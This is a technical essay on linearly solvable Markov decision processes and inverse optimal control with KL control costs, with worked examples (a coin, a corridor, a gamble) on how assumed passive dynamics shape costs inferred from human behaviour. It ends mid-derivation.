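# Passive dynamics and KL control costs as a model of the people whose behaviour is observed

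## The linearly solvable decision problem and its inverse

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from a record of behaviour, the costs or rewards that would make that behaviour optimal. Control engineers call it inverse optimal control. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its usual form in 2000, when they described it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, as the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts: modelling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward function with which it can behave successfully in some domain. The person, animal or program whose behaviour an observer records is called the demonstrator here, and the observer's aim is to find the demonstrator's costs. (A reward is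 a cost with the sign reversed.)

To infer costs from behaviour, an observer must assume something about how costs produce behaviour. One family of methods assumes that the world, left alone, would move from state to state with certain probabilities, called the passive dynamics. The demonstrator can change these probabilities, but any change incurs a cost given by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A decision problem of this kind is called a linearly solvable Markov decision process (LMDP). LMDPs are attractive because optimal behaviour has an explicit formula, which an observer can invert to recover the costs. However, somebody has to specify the passive dynamics, which is difficult at least when the demonstrators are human.

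### States, costs and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process describes a demonstrator who moves through a set of states, one step at a time. In the ordinary version, the demonstrator in state x picks an action a, such as "go left", and the action determines the transition probabilities p(x'|x, a), the chance of each possible next state x'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each step has a cost, and in the simplest setting the process stops at a terminal state, the goal. The demonstrator wants to minimize the total cost.

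Choosing the cheapest action at every step does not achieve this, because a cheap step may lead somewhere expensive. What the demonstrator needs is the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost from x onward under optimal behaviour. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(x) = min over a of { cost(x, a) + Σ p(x'|x, a) v(x') }

The sum runs over next states x'. The cost-to-go from a state is the cost of the best step plus the expected cost-to-go from the state that step leads to. The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, inside a minimisation on one of them, so in general a computer has to find v by repeatedly searching over the actions.

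The inverse problem shares this difficulty and has a worse one, which is that many cost functions make the same behaviour optimal. A cost of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every behaviour optimal, so no record of actions can rule it out. Even if we exclude such degenerate answers, a demonstrator who always takes the best action will take it whether it is slightly or much better than the alternatives, so we can't infer the size of the difference from the record.

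KL divergence is the last ingredient. For two distributions u and p over the same outcomes,

KL(u||p) = Σ u(x') log [u(x') / p(x')]

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Turning a fair coin into one that always lands Tails gives 1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2, or 0.69 nats. If u gives some probability to an outcome that p rules out, the divergence is infinite.

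### Todorov's formulation

The continuous-time form came first. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), the physicist Hilbert Kappen took a class of noisy control problems whose governing equation is nonlinear in the cost-to-go and made the equation linear with a logarithmic change of variable. He traced the change of variable to Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Wendell Fleming. A year later, Emanuel Todorov developed a version with discrete states and time steps in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), whose notation is used here, gives a fuller account.

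Todorov's starting point was that a symbol like "go left" has meaning only through the transition probabilities it brings about. He therefore dropped the symbols and let the demonstrator choose the probabilities directly. Write p(x'|x) for the passive dynamics and u(x'|x) for the controlled dynamics, the distribution that the demonstrator chooses. The cost of one step is

q(x) + KL(u(·|x) || p(·|x))

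where q(x), the state cost, is how undesirable it is to be in x, and the KL term is the control cost. The function q can be anything. The choice of u is free except for one rule, that u(x'|x) = 0 wherever p(x'|x) = 0. The rule keeps the divergence finite, and it also prevents the demonstrator from jumping straight to the goal or making any other move that is physically impossible.

The optimal choice now follows by algebra, in the steps that Todorov set out in the supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. Put the new cost into the Bellman equation:

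v(x) = q(x) + min over u of { Σ u(x'|x) log [u(x'|x) / p(x'|x)] + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') }

Define the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Then v(x') = −log z(x'), and the two sums merge into one:

Σ u(x'|x) log [ u(x'|x) / (p(x'|x) z(x')) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between u and the product pz, except that pz does not sum to 1. Call its sum G(x):

G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

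G(x) is the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing pz by G(x) makes it a proper distribution, and the correction comes out of the logarithm as a separate term, since the probabilities u(x'|x) sum to 1. The expression to minimise becomes

−log G(x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) z(·) / G(x) )

Only the second term depends on u, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when its two distributions coincide. So the optimal controlled dynamics are

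u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G(x)

With this choice the minimum is −log G(x), which leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Taking exp(−·) of both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G(x)

G(x) is a weighted sum of the values of z, so this equation is linear in z, which gives the framework its name. At a terminal state, z(x) = exp(−q(x)). Solving one system of linear equations gives the cost-to-go at every state, without a search over actions.

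If the process never stops and the demonstrator minimises the average cost per step, the equation becomes an eigenvalue problem, which is still linear. If the demonstrator discounts future costs, the equation is no longer linear, but the formula for u* keeps the same form. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* that the original problem can also be stated over whole paths. Under optimal control, the probability of a path is its passive probability times exp(−total state cost along it), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

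The framework is still in use, sometimes in modified form. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an LMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process plus a default policy, a distribution over actions that represents uncontrolled behaviour. The default policy plays the same role as the passive dynamics, which are a distribution over next states.

### A coin and a corridor

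Todorov's own smallest example is a coin. The passive coin is fair. Heads costs 1 and Tails costs 0, and the demonstrator may bias the coin at a price. Each toss stands alone, so the cost-to-go after the toss is just the cost of the face that came up: v(Heads) = 1 and v(Tails) = 0. The desirabilities are exp(−1) = 0.368 and 1, and

G = 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684

u*(Heads) = 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.684 = 0.27

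The table compares this bias with some others, all in nats.

| Probability of Heads | Expected state cost | Control cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no control) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 (optimal) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.00 (always Tails) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Forcing Tails every time is worse than leaving the coin alone. The optimal demonstrator still gets Heads about a quarter of the time, even though Heads is strictly worse and the demonstrator could rule it out. Behaviour in an LMDP is generally random in this way, and the randomness is part of the optimal policy rather than an error added to it.

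The coin has no future, so it does not exercise the linear equation. A corridor with two rooms and an exit does. Suppose that a person without any purpose would wander as follows: from room 1, stay or go to room 2 with equal chances; from room 2, go back to room 1 or out of the exit with equal chances. Every step spent in a room costs log 2, or 0.69, and the exit costs nothing. Then exp(−q) is ½ in both rooms, z(exit) = 1, and the linear equations are

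z(1) = ½ [ ½ z(1) + ½ z(2) ]

z(2) = ½ [ ½ z(1) + ½ ]

The first equation gives z(2) = 3 z(1). Substituting this into the second gives z(1) = 1/11 and z(2) = 3/11, so the costs-to-go are v(1) = log 11 = 2.40 and v(2) = log(11/3) = 1.30. The optimal demonstrator moves from room 1 to room 2 with probability (3/11) / (1/11 + 3/11) = 3/4, and leaves room 2 by the exit with probability 1 / (1 + 1/11) = 11/12.

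A person who moved passively from room 1 would, on average, take six steps to get out and incur a cost of 4.16. A person who went straight to the exit would take two steps, each with a state cost of 0.69 and a control cost of 0.69, for a total of 2.77. The optimal policy steers toward the exit more than the first person does and less than the second, and its expected cost is 2.40. Its control cost is 0.13 in room 1 and 0.41 in room 2, where the right move leads directly out.

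Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) express z, without any optimisation, as the average of exp(−total state cost) over paths drawn from the passive dynamics. From room 2, the path straight out has passive probability ½ and state cost log 2, so it contributes ½ × ½ = 0.25. The longer paths together add only about 0.02, which brings z to 3/11. A state is therefore desirable if passive wandering from it has a fair chance of ending at a low total cost.

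### From behaviour back to costs

Now let the observer see only the behaviour. For any two states a and b that can follow x, the formula for u* gives

u*(a|x) / u*(b|x) = [ p(a|x) / p(b|x) ] × exp( v(b) − v(a) )

because G(x) cancels. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

v(b) − v(a) = log [ u*(a|x) / u*(b|x) ] − log [ p(a|x) / p(b|x) ]

The difference in cost-to-go between two outcomes is the log-odds of the observed behaviour minus the log-odds of the passive dynamics. For the coin, the observer sees Heads with probability 0.27 and takes the passive coin to be fair. The passive log-odds are log 1 = 0, so the cost-to-go of Heads exceeds that of Tails by the observed log-odds of Tails, log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, or exactly 1 with the unrounded probability of 0.2689. In practice the observer estimates this difference from a finite number of tosses, and 27 Heads in 100 would give a standard error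 of about 0.23. The observer can recover only the difference, because adding the same amount to the cost of both faces would not change the demonstrator's behaviour.

With more than one step to go, the differences that behaviour gives are in v, and the observer needs a second step to reach q. It is the linear equation solved for the state cost:

q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

In the corridor the observer finds that the demonstrator leaves room 2 by the exit eleven times for each time it turns back, so v(1) − v(exit) = log 11. From room 1 the demonstrator moves on three times for each time it stays, so v(1) − v(2) = log 3. Setting v(exit) = 0 gives v(1) = log 11 and v(2) = log(11/3). Then

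q(1) = log 11 + log( ½ × 1/11 + ½ × 3/11 ) = log 11 + log(2/11) = log 2

q(2) = log(11/3) + log( ½ × 1/11 + ½ × 1 ) = log(11/3) + log(6/11) = log 2

The calculation recovers both state costs exactly. Setting v(exit) to zero did not affect them, because adding a constant to every v changes the cost of the exit by that constant and leaves q in the two rooms unchanged.

The ambiguity of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not arise here. When a demonstrator's control cost is a KL divergence, their behaviour shows how strongly they prefer one state to another as well as which one they prefer, because the odds of going to a over b grow smoothly with the amount by which b's cost-to-go exceeds a's. And a state cost of zero everywhere no longer makes every behaviour optimal, only the passive dynamics.

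Todorov included an early version of this inverse method in the 2009 paper, and Dvijotham and Todorov developed it fully in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010). Their data are transitions, each a state and the one that followed it, drawn from the optimal controlled dynamics. The transitions need not form whole trajectories, and the observer need not see any actions or costs. Given the passive dynamics p, the method estimates v from the transitions, then computes z, u* and q using the formulas above. Dvijotham and Todorov thought the method well suited to cognitive science and neuroscience, where the costs themselves are of interest, whereas much of the earlier work in machine learning was aimed only at building a controller that mimics the expert.

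The fitting is by maximum likelihood: the method looks for the function v under which the observed transitions are most probable. If d(x) is the number of transitions that arrive in x and c(x) the number that start from x, the quantity to minimise is

L(v) = Σ d(x) v(x) + Σ c(x) log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

This function is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Dvijotham and Todorov minimised it with Newton's method. Earlier algorithms repeatedly solved the decision problem for a candidate cost function, compared the result with the data and revised the cost function. Fitting v instead of q avoids solving the decision problem. When the number of states is large, v can be written as a weighted sum of given features, and the problem remains convex in the weights.

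In one simulation, Dvijotham and Todorov gave the algorithm the exact optimal transition probabilities for bringing a pendulum upright. It recovered the optimal policy almost perfectly, with an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 and 57.21 for two earlier algorithms. Those two used coarser sets of actions, so the gap partly reflects limited computation. Another test departed from the model's assumptions, because the demonstrator solved an ordinary Markov decision process on a grid, with discrete actions and no KL cost. The inferred policy was still only 6 per cent worse than optimal on a grid of size 9, and 0.3 per cent worse on one of size 40. When the method had finite data, 12,000 transitions from a swinging pendulum, estimating v separately for every state worked quite poorly, and good results required smoothing across neighbouring states. In the 2009 paper's simulation of a car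 on a hill, the method could not infer a cost-to-go for states where no recorded transition landed.

In all of these tests the demonstrator was a program, and the experimenters could work out suitable passive dynamics from the simulation they had built. For the pendulum, the passive dynamics came from gravity, friction and noise. For the grid, they followed from the known actions and were uniform over the neighbouring squares, which is the case that links the method to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used alternative. The tests are good evidence that the inverse step works when p is right, but they provide little evidence about a demonstrator for whom nobody has written down p.

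Later methods have relaxed other parts of the set-up. Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control*, objected that the 2010 approach assumes the demonstrator can specify state transitions directly, and gave a convex method for demonstrators who choose control inputs instead. Their method also takes as given the reference distribution from which it measures the demonstrator's departures.

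This follows from the formula for u*. The observer sees the product of p and z, rescaled, and must divide by p to isolate z. The full likelihood of the data contains a further term, Σ log p(x'|x) over the observed transitions, which Dvijotham and Todorov dropped because it does not vary with v once p is fixed. They remarked that future work might use it to learn p, under some regularising assumptions. In their method, the observer must supply p both to infer v from behaviour and to compute q from v.

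## Choosing a distribution over next states instead of an action

The formula for u* rests on the strong assumption that the demonstrator can choose any distribution over next states that the passive dynamics leave possible. *Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) contrasts this with an ordinary Markov decision process, where the demonstrator has a finite set of actions, each with its own transition matrix. How much the extra freedom matters depends on where the randomness comes from. People control the probabilities when they decide at random whether to turn left or right, but they don't control a lottery draw after buying a ticket.

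### Reshaping, shifting and choosing

In the discrete LMDP, the demonstrator can reshape the passive distribution at will. Suppose a walker steps left with probability ¼, stays put with probability ½ and steps right with probability ¼ under the passive distribution. The walker can choose instead to go left or right with equal probability and never stay, at a control cost of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Going right every time has a control cost of log 4, or 1.39 nats.

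The only transitions an LMDP forbids are those that are impossible under the passive dynamics. This rule, the support constraint, does not distinguish unlikely events that effort can bring about from those that no effort can affect. An LMDP demonstrator can make any event of passive probability p certain at a control cost of −log p nats. For a one-in-a-million lottery win, that is 13.8 nats, and a demonstrator who valued the prize at 20 nats would win more than 99 times in 100. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, describe the underlying condition as interchangeability, meaning that whatever the controls can accomplish could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A real lottery does not meet this condition, because a win can happen by chance but the player's effort cannot bring it about.

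Continuous problems give the demonstrator less freedom. In one dimension, the state moves by a(x)dt from its own drift, by u dt from the demonstrator's push, and by random noise of amplitude σ. Over a short time step h, the passive distribution of the next state is normal with mean x + h a(x) and variance hσ². Pushing moves the mean by hu and leaves the variance alone, so the demonstrator can shift the distribution but cannot change its shape. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance:

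KL = (hu)² / (2hσ²) = h u² / (2σ²)

This is the quadratic energy cost that control engineers commonly use.

The LMDP formula still holds here, so the demonstrator's best choice is the passive density multiplied by exp(−v) and rescaled. Over a short step, v is nearly a straight line with some slope m. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−m x') gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean lower by hσ²m. The best reshaping is therefore a shift, produced by the push u = −σ²m. With σ = 1, m = 2 and h = 0.01, the mean moves by −0.02, the variance stays at 0.01 and the step costs 0.02 nats. Dvijotham and Todorov state the general result that the extra freedom to reshape the density does not change the optimal control law as the time step shrinks to zero.

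The result requires the noise and the controls to act through the same channels. For an object with a position and a velocity, random forces fit the framework if the demonstrator also acts by applying force, but random jolts to the position do not. Todorov considered this requirement a more significant limitation than the KL form of the cost, since it excludes disturbances that act through channels the controls do not. In *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, Bušić and Meyn (2018) added wind and rain to Todorov's example of a car climbing a hill. They pointed out that the driver's control would modify the weather under the LMDP solution.

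Many human decisions fit neither description. The person chooses an action, and chance then picks the outcome from a distribution P(x'|x, a) that the person cannot alter. If π(a|x) is the probability of choosing a, the next state has the distribution

u(x'|x) = Σ π(a|x) P(x'|x, a)

When a person chooses between actions at random, the resulting distribution over next states is a weighted average of the distributions for the separate actions. The probability of each state must therefore lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the actions give it. If one action leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, the person can only set the probability of state 1 to a value from 0.3 to 0.7.

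### A KL cost on next states or on actions

When outcomes are random, it matters whether the KL cost applies to next states or to actions. Let π₀(a|x) be the default policy, which gives the demonstrator's action probabilities when they make no effort, and let p(x'|x) be the next-state distribution it produces. The cost on next states is KL(u||p), where u is the next-state distribution the demonstrator chooses, and the cost on actions is KL(π||π₀), where π is the demonstrator's policy.

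The two are related through the chain rule for KL divergence, which Garrabé and colleagues also use in their derivations. The rule splits the divergence between two joint distributions into a part for one variable and an average part for the other variable given the first. Apply it to the pair (action, next state). Taking the action first, the divergence is KL(π||π₀) plus nothing, because once the action is fixed the same chances apply with or without effort. Taking the next state first, it is KL(u||p) plus a remainder. The two totals must be equal:

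KL(π||π₀) = KL(u||p) + Σ u(x') KL( π(a|x') || π₀(a|x') )

Here π(a|x') is the probability that the action was a, given that x' followed. The remainder is an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative, and the cost on next states never exceeds the cost on actions. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same source of noise cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

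The remainder is zero when each action always leads to its own distinct next state, because the action can then be inferred from the next state. It is largest when the next state gives no information about the action. The table shows both costs, in nats, for a demonstrator who always takes the first of two actions when the default is to take each half the time.

| Chance of state 1 after each action | Cost on actions | Cost on next states |
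|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Dvijotham and Todorov show that an LMDP is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem with deterministic outcomes in which the demonstrator randomises over actions and is rewarded for doing so. Any action costs are built into the passive dynamics, which give actions with higher costs lower probability. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* keeps actions in its definition but places the KL cost on the next-state distributions they induce. Its learner samples the next state directly and never computes a policy over actions, which assumes that the available actions can produce the sampled state.

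For an observer the difference can be large. If the demonstrator incurs the KL cost on actions and cannot alter the outcomes, the same algebra as before gives the optimal policy

π*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) exp( −Σ P(x'|x, a) v(x') )

The demonstrator averages the cost-to-go over chance outcomes and then takes the exponential. In an LMDP the exponential comes first, because G(x) is an average of exp(−v).

If the two actions lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a demonstrator who chooses the first 90 per cent of the time reaches state 1 on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of occasions. An observer who applies the LMDP formula to the next states, with passive dynamics that make both states equally likely, infers a difference in cost-to-go of log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66 nats between them. An observer who applies the action formula divides the log-odds of the choices, log 9 = 2.20, by 0.4, the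 difference between the actions' probabilities of reaching state 1. This gives a difference between the states of 5.49 nats, about eight times as much. The LMDP observer can never infer more than log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 nats from this pair of actions, however strongly the demonstrator prefers state 1.

### A gamble outside the demonstrator's control

In that example, the LMDP solution gets the direction of the preference right and only the size wrong. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021), which proposed the LMDP as a model of planning in the brain, describes a task in which the direction is wrong too. From the starting state, one action leads with certainty to a gamble and the other to a safe state. Both actions available at the gamble give a reward of +10 or −10 at even odds. The gamble is worth 0 on average and the safe state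 is worth more, yet the LMDP solution favours the gamble.

To see by how much, let the safe state pay a sure reward of 1, let the default be uniform, and measure rewards in nats. The value of a state is minus its cost-to-go. An LMDP demonstrator values the gamble at

log( 0.5 e¹⁰ + 0.5 e⁻¹⁰ ) = 9.31

A demonstrator who expects to control the outcome of the draw values the gamble at just under 10. Raising the chance of winning from one half to near certainty has a control cost of log 2, which leaves 10 − 0.69 = 9.31. At the starting state, this demonstrator picks the gamble more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A demonstrator with a KL cost on actions values the gamble at 0 and picks the safe state with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent.

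Suppose an observer knows the payoffs, assumes an LMDP, and sees a person choose the safe state 90 per cent of the time. The log-odds of 2.20 imply that the safe state is worth 2.20 more than the gamble, so the gamble must be worth 1 − 2.20 = −1.20. Under the LMDP, the payoffs alone would make it worth 9.31. To explain the difference, the observer has to posit an extra state cost of 10.5 nats at the gamble, which looks like an intense dislike of gambling. An observer whose model left the gamble's outcome to chance would need an extra cost of only 1.2 nats.

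The error grows with the stakes. By the same formula, a gamble of plus or minus 0.1 has a value of 0.005 instead of 0, while the value is 0.43 for stakes of 1 and 2.31 for stakes of 3. The overvaluation is about half the variance of the payoff for small stakes, and approaches the stake minus 0.69 for large ones. An LMDP demonstrator therefore appears risk-seeking wherever it cannot control outcomes, and an observer who assumes people are LMDP demonstrators will find ordinary people unexpectedly risk-averse.

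The outcomes at the gamble mislead the observer too. They split evenly, just as they would without control. If the observer does not know the payoffs, the inverse formula gives

v(lose) − v(win) = log(0.5/0.5) − log(0.5/0.5) = 0

and the observer concludes that the person is indifferent between winning 10 and losing 10. In fact the even split carries no information about the person's preferences, because it would have been the same for anyone. If the observer does know the payoffs, the split at least exposes the mistake: under the LMDP a loss has a probability of about two in a billion, and a single one should make the observer doubt the model.

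A change in the assumed attitude to risk does not repair this. Dvijotham and Todorov extend the LMDP to a contest with an imaginary adversary, whose strength is a parameter α. Their equation for the cost-to-go gives the gamble a value of

log( 0.5 e^(10(1−α)) + 0.5 e^(−10(1−α)) ) / (1 − α)

which is 9.31 at α = 0 and falls toward 0 as α approaches 1. Their inverse method also carries over when the observer knows α. But the same α applies in every state. Near α = 1 the starting state would have a value close to the plain average of its two branches, as though the person could not choose between them either. The observer needs a way to tell apart the states in which the person decides from those in which chance does.

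### When the assumption does little harm

In many tasks the problem hardly arises. Piray and Daw give the examples of pressing a lever and of walking through a maze, where one step leads to each adjacent location. Each action in such tasks leads to its own next state, so the two KL costs are equal. The support constraint also helps in the maze, because it limits the demonstrator to neighbouring locations and rules out moves through walls. The remaining randomness in the behaviour then comes from the person's own choice, which the person does control.

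For tasks in which actions have random outcomes, Piray and Daw's model first solves the problem as though the agent could control every transition. It then finds the action probabilities whose resulting distribution over next states is closest, in squared error, to the ideal one. Todorov had used a similar step when approximating ordinary decision problems. Suppose the first action leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and both otherwise lead to state 2. If state 1 is worth 0.25 nats more than state 2 and the default distribution is even, the ideal probability of state 1 is 0.56. Choosing the first action with probability π gives state 1 a probability of 0.3 + 0.4π, so the model sets π = 0.66. If state 1 is worth 2 nats more, the ideal probability is 0.88. No policy can raise the probability above 0.7, so the model chooses the first action every time.

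Piray and Daw applied this to the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. The first choice leads to one of two second-stage states, usually by a common transition (probability 0.7) and otherwise by a rare one (0.3). A second choice may then earn a reward, with a probability that drifts over time. A person who plans will repeat the first choice if a reward followed a common transition, but will tend to switch if it followed a rare one, because the other first choice leads to the rewarded state more often. People and animals show this pattern in part, and the simulated model reproduces it.

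The match shows that the approximation can still work with a moderate amount of chance, but it is weak evidence that people treat chance as controllable. A planner that treated the transitions as outside its control would produce the same pattern of staying and switching. The task is also symmetrical, so assuming control over the transitions favours neither action. A model that predicts the direction of choices well may still be a poor basis for inferring costs. In the earlier example, the LMDP with its extra step and the model with a KL cost on actions both imply that the demonstrator prefers state 1, but their estimates of the strength of that preference differ by a factor of eight.

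The extra step does not help with the gamble. Both actions give the same even odds, so every policy is equally close to the ideal. By then the model has also already used the inflated value of 9.31 to make its first choice. Piray and Daw conjectured that most tasks people solve readily are nearly controllable. They predicted that in tasks like the gamble, people would either make more mistakes or avoid mistakes by planning more laboriously, which should take measurably longer. In 2021 they knew of no test of these predictions. If people do make the LMDP's mistake, the assumption describes them better than it appears to, and an observer who corrects for uncontrollable chance will misinterpret their behaviour.

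### Methods that leave chance alone

The more direct remedy is to include the limits of control in the problem. Bušić and Meyn divide the state into a part that the controller moves and a part that nature moves, such as the weather. Given the current state, the next value of nature's part does not depend on what the controller does now, and the KL cost applies only to the part the controller moves. The optimal policy then averages future value over nature inside the exponential, as in the action formula above. If nature determines the outcome of the gamble, the gamble has the correct value of 0.

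The linear equation then no longer holds. Bušić and Meyn instead start with zero weight on the state reward, where the uncontrolled behaviour is optimal, and use a differential equation to track the solution as the weight increases. They tested this on a simulated drone that has to reach a corner of a 15-by-15 grid in changing wind, a problem with 1,125 states. The computation took less than an hour on a laptop. Far from the target the drone used little control, and they thought it was most likely waiting for the wind to turn in its favour. In an LMDP the drone could have chosen the wind, so it would have had no reason to wait. Their method computes behaviour from costs and does not address the inverse problem of inferring costs from behaviour.

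In control theory, a line of work by Giovanni Russo and colleagues does both. The survey by Garrabé and Russo (2022), *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, sets out the general problem: the decision-maker chooses a randomised policy, and the probabilities with which the system responds are a fixed constraint. Garrabé, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, then developed the inverse method that their shorter conference paper had introduced. Their demonstrator incurs a KL cost for departing from a reference that has two parts, a reference policy and a reference system. The optimal probability of an action is proportional to

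(reference probability of the action) × exp( −D − C )

where C is the expected cost-to-go after the action and D is the KL divergence of the real system's response from the reference system's response. If the two systems are the same, D is zero and only the KL cost on actions remains.

As in the 2010 method for LMDPs, the observer fits the cost-to-go by maximum likelihood, and the problem is convex in the feature weights, even when the system is nonlinear and random. The observer has to supply a model of the system's responses, which can come from separate data. The observer also has to see the actions, whereas the 2010 method needed only states. If the observer saw only the next states, the likelihood would have to sum over the actions that could have produced each one, and the problem would in general no longer be convex.

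Under this approach, both actions in the gamble have the same expected cost-to-go, so the model predicts an even choice between them however the person values winning and losing. The likelihood is therefore flat, and the observer correctly infers nothing about the payoffs from this state. The choice at the starting state still shows how the person values the gamble as a whole.

Garrabé and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using about 300 recorded pairs of states and actions. It recovered the cost in 40 seconds on average, while two maximum-entropy methods took 25 and 28 minutes. The recovered cost was also closer to the true one, with a discrepancy of 0.0016 compared with 0.0047 and 0.124. They also inferred a navigation cost from four runs of a small wheeled robot, and a controller built from that cost brought the robot to its destination from new starting positions.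 The pendulum comparison favours their method because the demonstrator was their own optimal policy, computed from the same reference they later gave the inverse algorithm. If the demonstrator were a person, the observer would not know the reference policy, or even whether one existed.

Later methods for random systems do without such a reference. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) estimates a cost function from recorded states and actions, and *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (2026) does so from noisy recordings. Without the reference, the cost is ambiguous again. According to the 2025 paper, the data may not identify the true cost, and a controller built from the estimate may then differ from the expert's. In the 2026 paper's set-up, multiplying the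 cost by any positive number leaves the expert's policy optimal, so an observer can learn which states the demonstrator prefers but has no unit for measuring how strongly. A KL cost on actions provides that unit and still allows outcomes to be random.

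## KL divergence as the price of control

An observer infers every other cost in units of the KL cost, whether the KL cost applies to next states or to actions. In the discrete problem, the KL cost depends only on probabilities, so making any event of passive probability p certain has a KL cost of −log p. This is 0.69 nats at p = 0.5 and 4.61 nats at p = 0.01.

These KL costs add up along a path, so the total for a demonstrator who follows one fixed path is minus the logarithm of the path's passive probability. Dvijotham and Todorov use this to find the most likely path under optimal control, which is the lowest-cost path in a deterministic problem where a step from x to x' has cost q(x) − log p(x'|x). In the corridor, the direct path out of room 1 has cost 2.77, so its probability under optimal control is exp(−2.77)/z(1) = (1/16)/(1/11) = 11/16, which agrees with the product of the step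 probabilities, ¾ × 11/12.

The KL term has a weight of one, which fixes the scale. Suppose a demonstrator instead weights each nat of control by λ. Dividing all costs by λ does not change the best behaviour, so an observer who assumes a weight of one recovers q/λ rather than q. Someone with a state cost of 2 on Heads and a KL weight of 2 biases the coin exactly as Todorov's demonstrator does. A large inferred cost can therefore mean either that the person dislikes the state or that their KL weight is small.

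### Why the demonstrator stops short of certainty

Most control is partial. Raising the probability of an event from p to r costs

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log[(1 − r)/(1 − p)]

and the slope of this expression in r is the log-odds of r minus the log-odds of p. The slope is zero at r = p and grows without limit as r approaches 1. For the fair coin, the first percentage point of bias toward Tails costs 0.0002 nats and the last one, from 99 per cent to 100, costs 0.056. Each point saves the demonstrator 0.01 in expected state cost. The demonstrator stops where the slope equals 1, at 73 per cent Tails.

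The demonstrator can rule out the bad outcome entirely at a finite KL cost, but removing the last of its probability is never worthwhile as long as the outcome's own cost is finite. For the demonstrator to reduce the probability of Heads to 1 per cent, Heads would have to cost 4.6 nats instead of 1.

### Quadratic effort in continuous time

Todorov's continuous problem has the dynamics

dx = a(x)dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω)

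Here a is the drift, u is the demonstrator's push, ω is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter) and the matrix B converts forces into changes of state. In Todorov's example of a point of mass m on a line, the state is position and velocity, and B is (0, 1/m) because a force changes only the velocity directly.

During a short step h, the push and the noise enter together as B times the vector w = hu + σ√h ε, where ε is standard normal. If the columns of B are linearly independent, the next state determines w, so the KL divergence between the controlled and passive next states equals the divergence between the two distributions of w. The previous section's one-dimensional formula then applies to each component of w, and the costs add up to

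KL = h‖u‖² / (2σ²)

The KL cost does not depend on B. A heavier mass responds less to both the push and the noise, and the cost depends only on the ratio of the two responses. A push that moves the mean by k standard deviations of the passive noise has a KL cost of k²/2 nats, which is half a nat for one standard deviation and 4.5 nats for three.

With u = 2 and σ = 1, the demonstrator's control cost is 2 nats per second, however finely we divide the second into steps. Halving the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, by contrast, adds ½(¼ − 1 + log 4) ≈ 0.32 nats at every step, however short. That comes to 32 nats per second at 100 steps per second, and 318 at 1,000. The total grows without limit as the steps get shorter, so in continuous time the demonstrator can push against the noise but cannot reduce it at any finite control cost.

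### The coupling between noise and effort

Since σ² is in the denominator, halving σ quadruples the KL cost of the same push. In the example above, the cost rises from 2 nats per second to 8. Dvijotham and Todorov list this link between noise and control cost among the unusual aspects of their problem class, and the linear equation depends on it.

To see why, take one dimension and separate the two quantities. Let the effort cost be ½Ru², let the push move the state by bu dt, and let the noise have amplitude c. The best push is −(b/R)v', where v' is the slope of the cost-to-go. Putting it into the continuous-time Bellman equation leaves two terms that matter here:

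−(b²/2R)(v')² + (c²/2)v''

Now substitute v = −λ log z. The first term becomes −(λ²b²/2R)(z'/z)², and the second contributes +(λc²/2)(z'/z)² along with a term in z''. The squared terms cancel only if

c² = λb²/R

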